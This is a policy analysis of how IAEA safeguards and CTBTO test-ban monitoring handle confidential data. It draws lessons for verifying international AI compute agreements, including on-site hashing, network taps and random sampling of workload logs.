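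A company that holds nuclear material reports to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. The reports record changes in the stock, itemise what is there, and reconcile the two. The IAEA receives about 700,000 accounting entries each year, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Staff compare the entries with one another. For example, if one country reports that it shipped uranium abroad, the receiving country should report the same shipment.

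The IAEA also collects its own evidence. Inspectors measure material, take samples and attach seals, and cameras record between visits. Some equipment sends its data directly to Vienna. Under Article 14 of the Additional Protocol, a state must permit and protect these transmissions, and the Agency may use satellite links if it consults the state first. Transmission still depends on the state's cooperation, which is why, starting in 2021, Iran could keep the recordings of some IAEA cameras.

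The Agency's modern surveillance cameras sign and encrypt their pictures inside a sealed housing. The signature reveals any altered picture, and encryption stops an outsider who taps the line from seeing the plant's guards and shipments. Neither protects against someone who covers the lens or stages a scene in front of it, so inspectors compare the pictures with seals and measurements.

In the European Union, the IAEA shares some of this equipment with Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, whose inspectors work for the European Commission. EU plants report to the Commission, which reports to the IAEA. Sharing a camera saves money and spares the plant a second set, but each inspectorate must still reach its own conclusion. The signature lets each check its copy of a picture without trusting the other. But an inspectorate that had the camera to itself before installation could have altered the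 software, so both need a chance to examine it. A camera shared by American and Chinese inspectors would face much more suspicion than one shared by Euratom and the IAEA, which are partners.

### Who may read the files

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the Agency to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information, and bars it from passing what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The Agency may, however, give specific information to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as far as the job requires. It may publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. These can include the approximate amount of nuclear material in a country and a list of the plants that hold it.

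Governments wanted more protection for their information when the Additional Protocol expanded what the IAEA could see. The IAEA recorded in 1997 that its Board wanted strict confidentiality rules for the new measures. Article 15 of the protocol therefore requires a "stringent regime" with general rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board approved the regime in 1997 and must review it periodically.

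According to the IAEA's 2014 report, its safeguards department runs a computer network separate from the rest of the Agency and logs all activity on it. Staff keep classified papers in safes inside secure offices, and the department encrypts laptops and memory sticks. Every employee signs a confidentiality undertaking, which still applies after they leave. The report gives no evidence of how well these precautions have worked. An international agency can dismiss an employee who sells secrets, but it has no criminal courts and would need a government to prosecute.

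The need-to-know rule keeps most employees from seeing most files. But for each country, a State evaluation group of specialists assesses everything the Agency has on it, including accounts, inspection results, satellite images and tips from other governments. The group needs all of this because a false declaration may show up only when someone compares sources. A spy in the group for Japan could therefore learn nearly everything the Agency knows about Japan, though little about other countries. An AI custodian would face the same problem if its analysts had to compare a laboratory's power readings, chip register and workload logs.

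States have some control over who inspects their plants. INFCIRC/153 requires the Agency to obtain a state's consent before assigning an inspector to it. The state can object when the Agency proposes the inspector or later, and the Agency must then propose someone else. Under the Additional Protocol, a state is taken to accept an official whom the Board has approved as an inspector unless it rejects that person within three months. Neither text requires the state to give a reason. If a state's repeated refusals hamper inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

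Under similar rules for AI, China and the United States could each reject all of the other's inspectors. But neither model text extends this right to the analysts in Vienna, who may see far more of a state's files than an inspector on a two-day visit.

The state concerned receives the results first, normally in a statement within 60 days of each inspection, and its authority decides whether to tell the plant. The Board receives a yearly report on safeguards in all countries, and more detail when something is wrong. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that material has stayed out of weapons, it may report the matter to the UN Security Council. Confidentiality is therefore weakest in a serious dispute, when the accused state may have the most reason to want it.

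Restricted Board papers can also leak. The IAEA marked the 2014 report for restricted distribution, but a website on arms control law has published it. That report covered general procedures and contained no plant secrets, but an AI custodian would have to assume that anything it sent to dozens of governments might become public.

### Design secrets that stay at the plant

The IAEA needs to know how a plant works to plan its checks. The state gives it the plant's location, capacity, general layout and the route that nuclear material takes through the building. Some drawings may contain trade secrets or information that would help another country make weapons material. Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 limits the Agency to the minimum information it needs and lets the state ask it to examine design information the state regards as particularly sensitive on the state's premises. The state then does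 not have to send that information to the Agency, but must keep it ready for further examination.

According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), such information normally stays at the plant under an IAEA seal. The seal lets inspectors confirm on their next visit that nobody has replaced the drawing, but it doesn't keep the contents secret from the plant's owner, who already knows them. A hash deposited with a custodian would similarly let inspectors confirm that nobody has changed an AI company's files.

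A state can also ask the Agency to treat a sensitive process step as a closed box, where inspectors measure the uranium going in and coming out but see less of what happens in between. During visits under the Additional Protocol, the state can ask for "managed access", such as a route through the building that avoids certain rooms. These arrangements must still let inspectors do their job.

In the United States, companies can request the on-site option through a formal procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, normally forwards their safeguards information to the IAEA. The NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lets a company ask the NRC not to send particularly sensitive information that the company customarily keeps confidential. The company must identify the document, or the relevant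 part of it, and explain its reasons. A request to keep the document from the American public does not count as a request to keep it from the IAEA. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and takes into account the IAEA's own duty of confidentiality. If the NRC agrees to the request, it chooses a place where IAEA staff can read the document.

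The rule leaves the decision with the government, so an AI company under a similar rule could ask to keep its training code on site but could not insist. If the US safeguards agreements allow it, paragraph (d) also lets the NRC withhold certain information from the IAEA entirely, even within the United States. The United States can do this because it accepts safeguards voluntarily, as a nuclear-weapon state. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a rival country would see it as a way to hide a forbidden training run.

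### Intelligence from other governments

Governments also give the Agency information about other countries they want it to investigate. A tip might concern an undeclared building or an attempt to buy centrifuge parts. Governments began doing this more after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme that checks of declared plants had not revealed. In the same year the Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, told the Board about using information that member states had gathered by their own means.

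Russia has objected to the Agency's growing use of this material. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) recounts that the IAEA called its new approach "information-driven safeguards", while Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven". They suspected that bad information could give the United States and its allies cover to interfere in countries where Russia had interests. The dispute sharpened after November 2011, when Director General Yukiya Amano, relying partly on intelligence from member states, suggested that Iran had done nuclear weapons work. Russia also disliked how information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran was handled. In 2012 it argued that member states should formally approve the Agency's plans. Iran, which has separately accused the IAEA of leaking its secrets, complained more bluntly. Its ambassador said that Western countries wanted access to the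 national security affairs of developing ones.

Hibbs, a safeguards specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, based his account partly on Russian statements in closed meetings and wrote that the details of Moscow's reservations were unclear. He thought the Agency needed outside information because states had broken their agreements and were unwilling to pay for many more inspections. But he warned that handling it carelessly would ruin the Agency's credibility. Governments often degrade satellite images before handing them over, to hide how good their satellites are, which makes the images harder to authenticate.

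In its 2014 report, the IAEA replied that tips from other states and organisations were a very small part of its information. That is probably true by volume, but a single tip about a hidden plant may lead to more inspections than thousands of routine accounting entries.

The Agency's better answer was that specialists check each tip against other evidence and that it always begins its follow-up by approaching the state in question. The report acknowledges that some tips lacked credibility, while others proved accurate. The Agency also resisted pressure in a well-known case in 2003, when Amano's predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work, shortly before the American-led invasion.

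These safeguards do not give the accused state a chance to test the evidence. For *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Gevorgyan (2026) interviewed Tariq Rauf, who formerly headed the IAEA office that coordinated verification policy. Rauf said that governments supplied intelligence on condition that the Agency did not show it to the accused country, and often insisted that their identity stay secret. He argued that the Agency, by definition, could not verify intelligence independently, so it had to find other evidence before acting further. Rauf sits on the advisory board of the PIR Center, the Russian think tank that published the interview, but Hibbs describes the problem similarly.

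Rauf's claim and the Agency's account can both be right. Inspectors cannot question a foreign spy about a document, but they can visit an address it mentions and take samples there. Tips that lead to a place or an object are therefore much easier to check than tips about what a scientist wrote.

An AI custodian would probably need tips as well, because a company will not send logs from a data centre it has hidden. Inspectors could check many tips in the same way, for example by visiting a warehouse to see whether it contains 10,000 chips. But if the tip were that a declared data centre ran a forbidden job last March, there might be nothing left to see, and the custodian would have to open the workload log. A government could then send a false tip about a rival's best laboratory, hoping to learn what inspectors found. Paragraph 5 would give that government no right to the findings, although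 it might learn some of them if it had a seat on the Board. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would receive the findings automatically.

### Why AI workload logs are harder to protect

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country and looked for an equivalent of each in computing and in AI model development. She judged feasibility by how complex the tool would be, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it, and how long it would take.

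The AI equivalent of the IAEA's itemised list of nuclear material would be a "hardware inventory report", in which a developer or data centre operator would give a central body a confidential list of its chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rated its feasibility as low because no body has the power to demand such reports. She gave a high feasibility rating to a database of public information about AI, modelled on one the IAEA uses to collect news, scientific articles and company announcements. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and it would need no confidential custodian. She rated voluntary reporting by companies between the two.

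The rating is low more because the institution doesn't exist than because the task is difficult. Data centre operators already know what hardware they own, and a national regulator could collect their lists first, as national authorities do for the IAEA. Krawec expected that confidentiality might make developers more willing to report. That seems plausible for an inventory of chips, but developers would have to disclose much more if they shared workload logs.

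Nuclear material records and AI workload logs differ in what a thief could do with them. A list of uranium batches gives the amount, enrichment and location of the material. It could help someone plan a theft or an air strike, but a government that wanted a bomb would still have to obtain the uranium. A workload log may include the valuable asset itself. Some nuclear documents, such as detailed centrifuge designs, are dangerous in a similar way, but the IAEA can do most of its accounting without them.

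| IAEA record | What a thief gains | Nearest AI record | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of material at a plant | Amounts and locations | Chip register | Computing capacity and locations |
| Receipts and shipments | The plant's output and the timing of transport | Telemetry | The timing and size of training runs |
| Sensitive plant designs | Engineering methods, which need a factory to use | Training code | Methods that a rival with chips can use quickly |
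| No close equivalent | – | Model checkpoint | The trained model itself |

Nuclear accounting can also work with less detail because uranium doesn't vanish or multiply. If someone removes material from the factory in the earlier example, the remaining stock no longer matches the records, and inspectors can check for this without knowing how the machines work. Copying a checkpoint, however, leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A verifier could measure the power supplied to a hall of chips without looking inside. That may be enough for a treaty that limits how many chips a country runs, but not for one that bans particular kinds of training.

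Paragraph 8 is therefore the most useful part of the IAEA's law for AI. It establishes that an international body can verify a state's compliance while a sensitive document stays on that state's premises. An AI agreement could apply the same principle to checkpoints and training code, although inspecting them would be different from inspecting a drawing. An inspector can study a drawing and remember the important dimensions. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, so a checkpoint is safer to show in that respect. But an inspector cannot learn much by looking at the weights, and has to run them on a computer that both sides trust. Training code is riskier to show than a checkpoint, because an expert might remember a new method after reading a few lines.

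Although the IAEA has many members, the United States and China have relatively little experience with these rules. As nuclear-weapon states, they do not have to place all their civilian nuclear material under safeguards. Each made a voluntary offer, under which the Agency selects plants to check. Their Additional Protocols, in force since 2002 for China and 2009 for the United States, contain only the measures each country chose to accept. The fullest version of the system applies to countries such as Japan and Canada. If an AI agreement copied that version, the United States and China would have to accept obligations they have largely avoided in the nuclear field.

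## How the CTBTO distributes monitoring data to all its members

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Unlike the IAEA, the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, gives its monitoring data to every government that has signed the treaty.

The readings come from a worldwide network called the International Monitoring System. In an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) ("It worries me when states allow a return to nuclear testing"), the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that 337 facilities are planned and more than 90% of the network is ready. The treaty text, in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), provides for 170 seismic stations to record shaking in the ground, 11 stations to detect sound in the oceans, 60 to detect very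 low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 radionuclide stations to check the air for radioactive particles. The remaining facilities are laboratories.

### From the station to Vienna

When an underground explosion shakes the ground, a seismic station records the movement as digital data. The system adds digital signatures and satellite timestamps. The data travel by satellite or land line over the CTBTO's network, which should deliver them within seconds. Some countries route them through a national centre first. Fifty of the seismic stations transmit data continuously, and the other 120 send them when the CTBTO in Vienna requests them.

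Software at the International Data Centre in Vienna detects signals and works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, members receive automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours. Analysts then correct the results and issue a bulletin within two days.

These readings can show where and when something exploded, but not reliably whether the explosion was nuclear. Radionuclide stations supply evidence of that by collecting particles and gas from the air and measuring their radioactivity. The wind may take days or weeks to carry the material to a station. An expert-reviewed report follows about three days after the station collects its sample. Because the sample does not show where the material came from, analysts use weather data to trace the air back to possible sources.

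The network carries a little over 30 gigabytes a day, including what Vienna sends out to members. A single AI chip sending data at 400 gigabits per second, as in the earlier example, would produce that much in 0.6 seconds. Sending every member all the raw data is therefore practical for monitoring earthquakes and explosions, but would not be practical for captures from network taps.

### Who reads the data and who judges

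Article IV of the treaty requires the secretariat to store all raw and processed data and give every member equal access. Governments log in through secure accounts. Many have set up a national data centre, usually at an earthquake institute or radiation agency, to study the data.

Access to raw data protects members against the custodian. If an official in Vienna left a suspicious signal out of a bulletin, any member government could still find it in the station's readings. A spy at the data centre would have little to steal, because most governments already receive the same files.

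Governments without seismologists benefit less from equal access to the data. The CTBTO therefore provides software and training, and in 2022 it launched the National Data Centres-for-All Initiative to help countries use the data. A government can also ask the CTBTO's data centre to screen events by criteria it chooses. The public has no such rights. Outside researchers must sign a contract, and the CTBTO forbids them to pass on the data or publish it in raw form.

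The data centre can filter out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states. In a dispute in February 2026, for example, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. In Floyd (2026), *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, the organisation replied that its network could detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It also said the network had found nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test, as quoted in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese research institute JIIA.

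Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, but that the data alone could not establish their cause. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, nevertheless had "virtually no doubt" that a tremor recorded in Kazakhstan came from an underground explosion, according to bne IntelliNews' *US official confident China shook Kazakhstan with underground nuclear weapons test* (2026). ThePrint reported that the station that recorded the tremor belongs to the CTBTO's network. China denied the American accusation of a nuclear test. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal but cautioned that it could not fix the location precisely, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

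Nobody in this dispute had to wonder whether the secretariat was hiding the readings, but the readings were too weak to settle the matter. The treaty also lets each government combine them with its own intelligence. An AI agreement that shared power data openly would probably lead to similar arguments about small or ambiguous changes.

### Confidentiality during on-site inspections

Inspectors could see military equipment that no seismic station would reveal, so the treaty's rules for inspections are much stricter. A government would have to base its request for an inspection on the network's data or on its own technical monitoring, such as satellites. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would then have to approve the request within 96 hours of receiving it. The team could have up to 40 people on site, or more if it drilled for samples, and no inspector could come from the accusing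 or the accused country.

The inspected state could cover sensitive equipment and declare up to 50 square kilometres of restricted sites. It could also examine every photograph and keep any that showed sensitive places unrelated to the inspection. It would have the final say on access, but if it restricted access, it would have to make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. It could limit radiation detectors to showing only whether the relevant kinds of radiation were present. A trusted cluster that released only a verdict would similarly limit what inspectors learned about an AI model.

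The findings would go to all members, but the inspected state would first have 48 hours to comment on the draft and identify material it thought should stay inside the secretariat. The Director-General would have to accept its changes "wherever possible". This protection is weaker if the inspected state agrees to admit an observer from the accusing state. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings throughout, and the observer may contact the accusing state's embassy at any time, so sensitive details could reach a rival government before anyone had edited the report.

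These rules have never been used in a real inspection, because inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in 2026. A rehearsal can improve the procedures, but it can't show how well they work when the host country is trying to hide a nuclear test.

### The Russian stations that went silent

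Although the secretariat has authority over the monitoring network, each state owns and runs the stations on its territory. The risk of this arrangement became clear on 8 August 2019, when an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

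Two days later the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov, the closest to the site, stopped transmitting. The South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline* described a simulation by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, which showed that any particles from the blast would probably have reached the two stations soon afterwards. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still sending data by 13 August. Two more, at Peleduy and Bilibino, were back by 20 August and sending readings from their time offline.

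Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Pollack (2019) reported a colleague's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other (*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*). His colleague's calculation does not rule out a shared network fault, which is roughly what Russia claimed. But Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) pointed out that the Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. Together with the timing at Dubna and Kirov, this makes a deliberate shutdown the likelier explanation, though nobody has proved it.

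Russia had a plausible motive. Radionuclide readings normally contain few military secrets, but the mix of radioactive substances in the air after this accident could have helped foreign experts work out the engine's design. The CTBTO would have sent the readings to all 184 countries that had then signed the treaty, including the United States. Russia's weather service later named four of the substances it had detected. According to Pollack, they confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission but revealed little else.

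Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said sending the data was voluntary and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sharing was "not binding", partly because the treaty was not in force (Finnegan 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*).

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States.

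If the treaty were in force, Russia would have a legal duty to provide data from its stations and not to interfere with the monitoring system. But this might not have settled the 2019 dispute, because the treaty lets states protect sensitive installations unrelated to it. Russia could have argued that a missile engine was unrelated to a ban on nuclear explosions.

Russia withdrew its ratification but remains a signatory, and Floyd told Kommersant that it still runs its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna. It finished the last of them, a seismic station on the Pacific island of Sakhalin, in December 2023, soon after the withdrawal. The CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data* described this as a 13-year project with the Russian Defence Ministry. Russia also receives data from other countries' stations, which probably gives it a reason to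 continue.

The network can also detect large explosions without the responsible country's help, because seismic waves cross borders. *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (Floyd, 2026) reports that the system detected every nuclear test North Korea declared, including the smallest, even though North Korea has never signed the treaty. A country therefore could not hide a large test by switching off its local stations, though it might hide a small release of radioactive material.

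### Which compute records every member could receive

Open distribution works for seismic readings because they show that something exploded but reveal little about the bomb, and because stations in several countries can record the same event. Only a few AI records have both properties.

Satellite images of data centres are the easiest monitoring data to share because private companies already sell them. A common archive would mostly help governments that have no satellites. The images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips are doing.

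Grid operators could supply monthly electricity totals for large sites, which reveal much less than frequent readings. Publishing hourly figures six months late would make them less useful to competitors, but the 90-day training run in the earlier example would be over before anyone saw the data. Governments would probably want to exclude military sites.

Two countries record each chip shipment, so if Taiwan reported sending 50,000 chips to Malaysia and Malaysia reported receiving 30,000, every member could see the difference. Sharing national totals would be enough for this, and leaving out serial numbers and buyers' names would make China less likely to object. The totals would omit smuggled chips and chips that a country made for itself.

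Workload logs and checkpoints should never go to all members. If 188 governments received a checkpoint, a thief could steal it by breaking into the least secure of their data centres.

| Record | What a verifier could learn | What the owner could lose | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New or growing sites | Little that a rival cannot already buy | All members |
| Monthly grid power | Approximate size of a site | Rough computing capacity | All members, perhaps without military sites |
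| Chip shipments by country | How many imported chips a country should have | Some trade information | All members |
| Chip register with serial numbers | Where each chip should be | Locations, customers and full capacity | The custodian's inspectors |
| Frequent telemetry | When large jobs ran | Training schedules and engineering skill | Selected analysts, with only the findings going to members |
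| Workload logs and checkpoints | What a company trained, and how | The model and its methods | A trusted cluster that releases only an agreed result |

### The proposed Global AI Monitoring Network

Andersson Sundén and colleagues borrow from the CTBTO in the proposal mentioned earlier, for an organisation that would monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud use. They call the data system a Global AI Monitoring Network. Its cloud data would be patterns in the use of APIs, the connections through which customers' software reaches an AI model, and companies could also volunteer telemetry. Unusual readings would automatically trigger inspections, member states could request others, and the largest sites would get routine visits. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and leaves much of the design open, including how sensitive the automatic triggers should be.

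Of the four data sources, only the grid and export data look suitable to share with every member. Patterns in API use could reveal a company's customers and how much they rely on it, so the organisation would have to restrict access to that data. Voluntary telemetry could help an honest company prove that it was following the rules, but a company that was breaking them would not volunteer any.

The network would be better at finding hidden data centres than forbidden jobs inside known ones. Suppose that each of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The site then uses 14 megawatts, a load that a grid operator would notice if no declared business explained it. But a training run just over the MIRI draft's limit would take about 700,000 chip-hours:

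700,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1 million kilowatt-hours

The whole site would use about 30 million kilowatt-hours in the same 90 days. If the forbidden run replaced permitted work, the site's electricity use might not change. The CTBTO can look for radioactive particles after a suspicious tremor, but a data centre releases nothing similar, so an inspector would need the workload log.

False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose that the network checks 1,000 large sites every week and wrongly flags 1% of the readings:

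1,000 × 52 × 0.01 = 520 false alarms a year

A new customer, a heatwave or a repair at a data centre could trigger a false alarm. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of false alarms but let more cheating go undetected. The CTBT asks members to announce large chemical explosions voluntarily so that nobody mistakes a mining blast for a nuclear test. Data centre operators could similarly announce expansions and long shutdowns, which would prevent some false alarms.

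The monitored state could also falsify its grid data or stop sending them, and no meter abroad would record the missing electricity. A data centre with its own gas turbines might not appear in grid data at all. The network would therefore need evidence from outside the country, such as satellite images and exporters' records. Article IV of the CTBT, which is not in force, already forbids members to interfere with each country's own monitoring. A multilateral AI treaty with the same protection would therefore be less novel than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest.

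The organisation could treat missing data as a reason to inspect, which might discourage a repeat of 2019. But it would have to allow time for repairs, since power cuts and rodents chewing the cables have caused the CTBTO's own lines to fail.

Automatic triggers would spare governments from having to make accusations, but they would also remove a safeguard. Under the CTBT, a government that makes an abusive inspection request may have to pay for the preparations and may lose its right to request inspections. These penalties would not apply to an automatic trigger, because no government would have made a request. A chip-exporting country could report shipments that never took place, making it look as though a rival had hidden thousands of chips, and so trigger an inspection without requesting one.

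As a compromise, an AI organisation could adapt a CTBT procedure. During a CTBT inspection, the team sends the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority votes to stop it. An AI organisation could first ask the monitored state to explain an abnormal reading. If the explanation was unconvincing, an inspection would follow unless a majority of members voted against it. The United States and China would then lose the power to block an inspection alone, which the MIRI draft gives them. Both might refuse to join for that reason. Neither has ratified even the CTBT, under which an inspection needs 30 votes before it can start.

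## Keeping records on site and checking them by random sample

A verifier can check a workload log while it stays in the data centre of the company that wrote it. The company can send the verifier fingerprints of the log and open a few randomly chosen parts in a sealed computer room on the same site. IAEA inspectors already examine some sensitive drawings at the plant, but they read the drawings themselves, whereas only computers would read the files in this design.

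The most detailed plan of this kind is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, whose researchers also wrote the draft treaty described earlier. It assumes two hostile governments with the world's best hackers, each colluding with its own companies. No confidential data may leave the monitored site, even if encrypted. The equipment should fit around existing AI chips and cost less than 10% as much as the chips, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and nobody has built the whole system.

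### One chatbot request, from network tap to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about a planned merger. The question travels down a cable to a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the answer comes back the same way. A network tap on the cable copies both, along with other customers' messages and the engineers' commands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes how such a tap would work. It collects packets, the small units in which networks carry data, into groups and calculates one hash for each group, without trying to tell one message from another. In the MIRI design, the tap also signs the hashes, and the verifier receives only these signed hashes.

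The company has reason to suspect the tap, which the verifier relies on, so an optical splitter made of fused glass fibres sends the company an identical copy of everything the tap transmits. The company recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the tap's. A rigged tap might still send hidden signals through the timing or colour of its light, so the company's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and resends it on its own schedule. A second splitter lets the verifier's equipment confirm that the company changed nothing. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Each side instead records when each hash arrives.

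The company stores the plaintext (the readable original) and writes a manifest that lists what data each run of hashes corresponds to. For example, an entry might link certain hashes to the answer to a particular request. At this stage, the manifest is the company's unverified claim.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the one covering the merger question. This challenge enters the sealed room through a data diode, which carries signals in only one direction. The company must then supply the plaintext, the manifest entry and whatever the room's computers need to repeat the job, including the model's weights, the software versions, the type of chip and the number of requests processed together.

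Three separate sets of computers receive identical copies of this material. The company trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set recalculates the hash, runs the merger question through the declared model and checks that it gives the same answer. Software then checks that the job complies with the treaty, for example by confirming that the model is on an approved list.

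Nothing leaves the room unless all three sets agree. If they find no problem, the output may be only the list of hashes they checked. If they find a violation, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The verifier learns whether the company kept the rules without reading about the merger.

For chatbots, the tapped cable carries the questions and answers. Training is harder to monitor because most of its traffic stays inside the data centre. Cankaya would either put the whole training cluster behind the taps or tap the much faster internal cables, probably copying only random samples of the traffic. A treaty that limits training, as the MIRI draft does, would therefore need training to be monitored, which is the less developed part of the design.

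### Random padding and shared fingerprints

Short, predictable records need the random padding described earlier, because a rival could otherwise guess their contents. For example, an hourly reading of how busy the chips are, given as a whole percentage, has only 101 possible values. The company would store the padding with each reading and produce both when the verifier challenged the hash.

Network traffic can be predictable too. An intelligence service could open an ordinary chatbot account, send a question and look for the matching hash to learn which building had answered it. Other customers' messages in the same group of packets would usually prevent a match, but there might be none when traffic is light.

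If a dishonest tap chose the random numbers itself, it could try different ones until the first few digits of the hash matched part of a secret. Leaking eight binary digits this way would take about 256 attempts per hash, and every hash would still be correct when the company recalculated it. Cankaya and colleagues describe a solution to a similar problem, in which spare fields in the packets' address labels could carry hidden messages. One device from each side commits to a number, both devices reveal their numbers, and the tap combines the two to fill the fields, so neither side can control the result alone. The same procedure could supply the random numbers for the hashes.

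A single deposited fingerprint can cover a million records. The company hashes each padded record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains. Eight record hashes become four, then two, then one. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. About a million records need 20 rounds, and the root is still 32 bytes long.

To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the company produces the record and 20 neighbouring hashes totalling 640 bytes, and the verifier uses them to recalculate the root. If the company had hashed all million records as one file, it would have to produce the whole file to prove anything about a single record. Each record needs its own padding because the proof for one record reveals the hash of the record next to it. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign such roots, so that a company could not drop hashes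 on their way to the verifier without leaving a gap.

### How many records to check

Let f be the share of records that show a violation and n the number the verifier checks. A randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − f, so all n are clean with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% show a violation | Chance of detection if 0.1% show a violation |
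|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of records that must be checked does not depend on the size of the archive. A random sample of 3,000 works as well for a billion records as for a million, so sampling is practical even at large sites.

The formula assumes that the company commits to its records before the verifier picks any, and that it cannot predict or influence which ones the verifier will pick. It also assumes that every check detects any violation in the record. If the software misses half the violations it examines, the chance of detection with 3,000 samples falls from 95% to 78%. The pool must also contain records of every job, since sampling cannot find a job that nobody recorded.

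The choice of sampling unit can matter more than the number of samples. In the earlier example, a forbidden training run took about 700,000 of the site's 21.6 million chip-hours, or 3.2%. If the verifier samples 100 chip-hours at random, it has a 96% chance of drawing at least one from the run. If the company instead files one record per job, and the forbidden run is one of 10,000 jobs, a random sample of 100 jobs has only a 1% chance of including it. A treaty would need to require that samples be weighted by the chip-hours each job used, or a company could hide one large job among thousands of small ones.

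Sampling is much weaker against rare misuse. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. A clean sample of 3,000 would give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the requests broke the rules, but 0.1% is 17 million requests. Such a sample might be enough to enforce a ban on running an unapproved model for the general public, but it would do little to enforce a ban on helping anyone design a biological weapon, because even one answer could be too many.

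Repeated checks raise the chance of detection. With 300 samples a month, the verifier has a 26% chance of catching a violation affecting 0.1% of records in one month and a 97% chance over a year. Cankaya expects this to deter governments that want to appear compliant, because cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the damage from exposure exceeds the expected gain. However, that damage depends on how other governments respond. If they would only protest, even a 95% chance of detection might not stop a state that expected a large military advantage.

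### Where the readable records stay

Somebody has to store the plaintext until the verifier asks for it, and it may include medical questions or classified documents. Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the risk, which an agreement could combine:

- Exempt customers who own only small amounts of data. They would simply assert that their use was compliant, and the verifier would check the identities of a few to make sure that they really were small.
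- Let the owners of the data keep their own logs and submit them on request. This suits large organisations, such as a bank that uses an AI company's model.
- Delete the records quickly, perhaps within days, if nobody has found a discrepancy.
- Encrypt the records and keep them in a physically secure data centre, in the data owner's own country, or both.
- Keep only a random sample. The verifier would choose from the hashes without seeing the data, and the company would store the chosen records and discard the rest.

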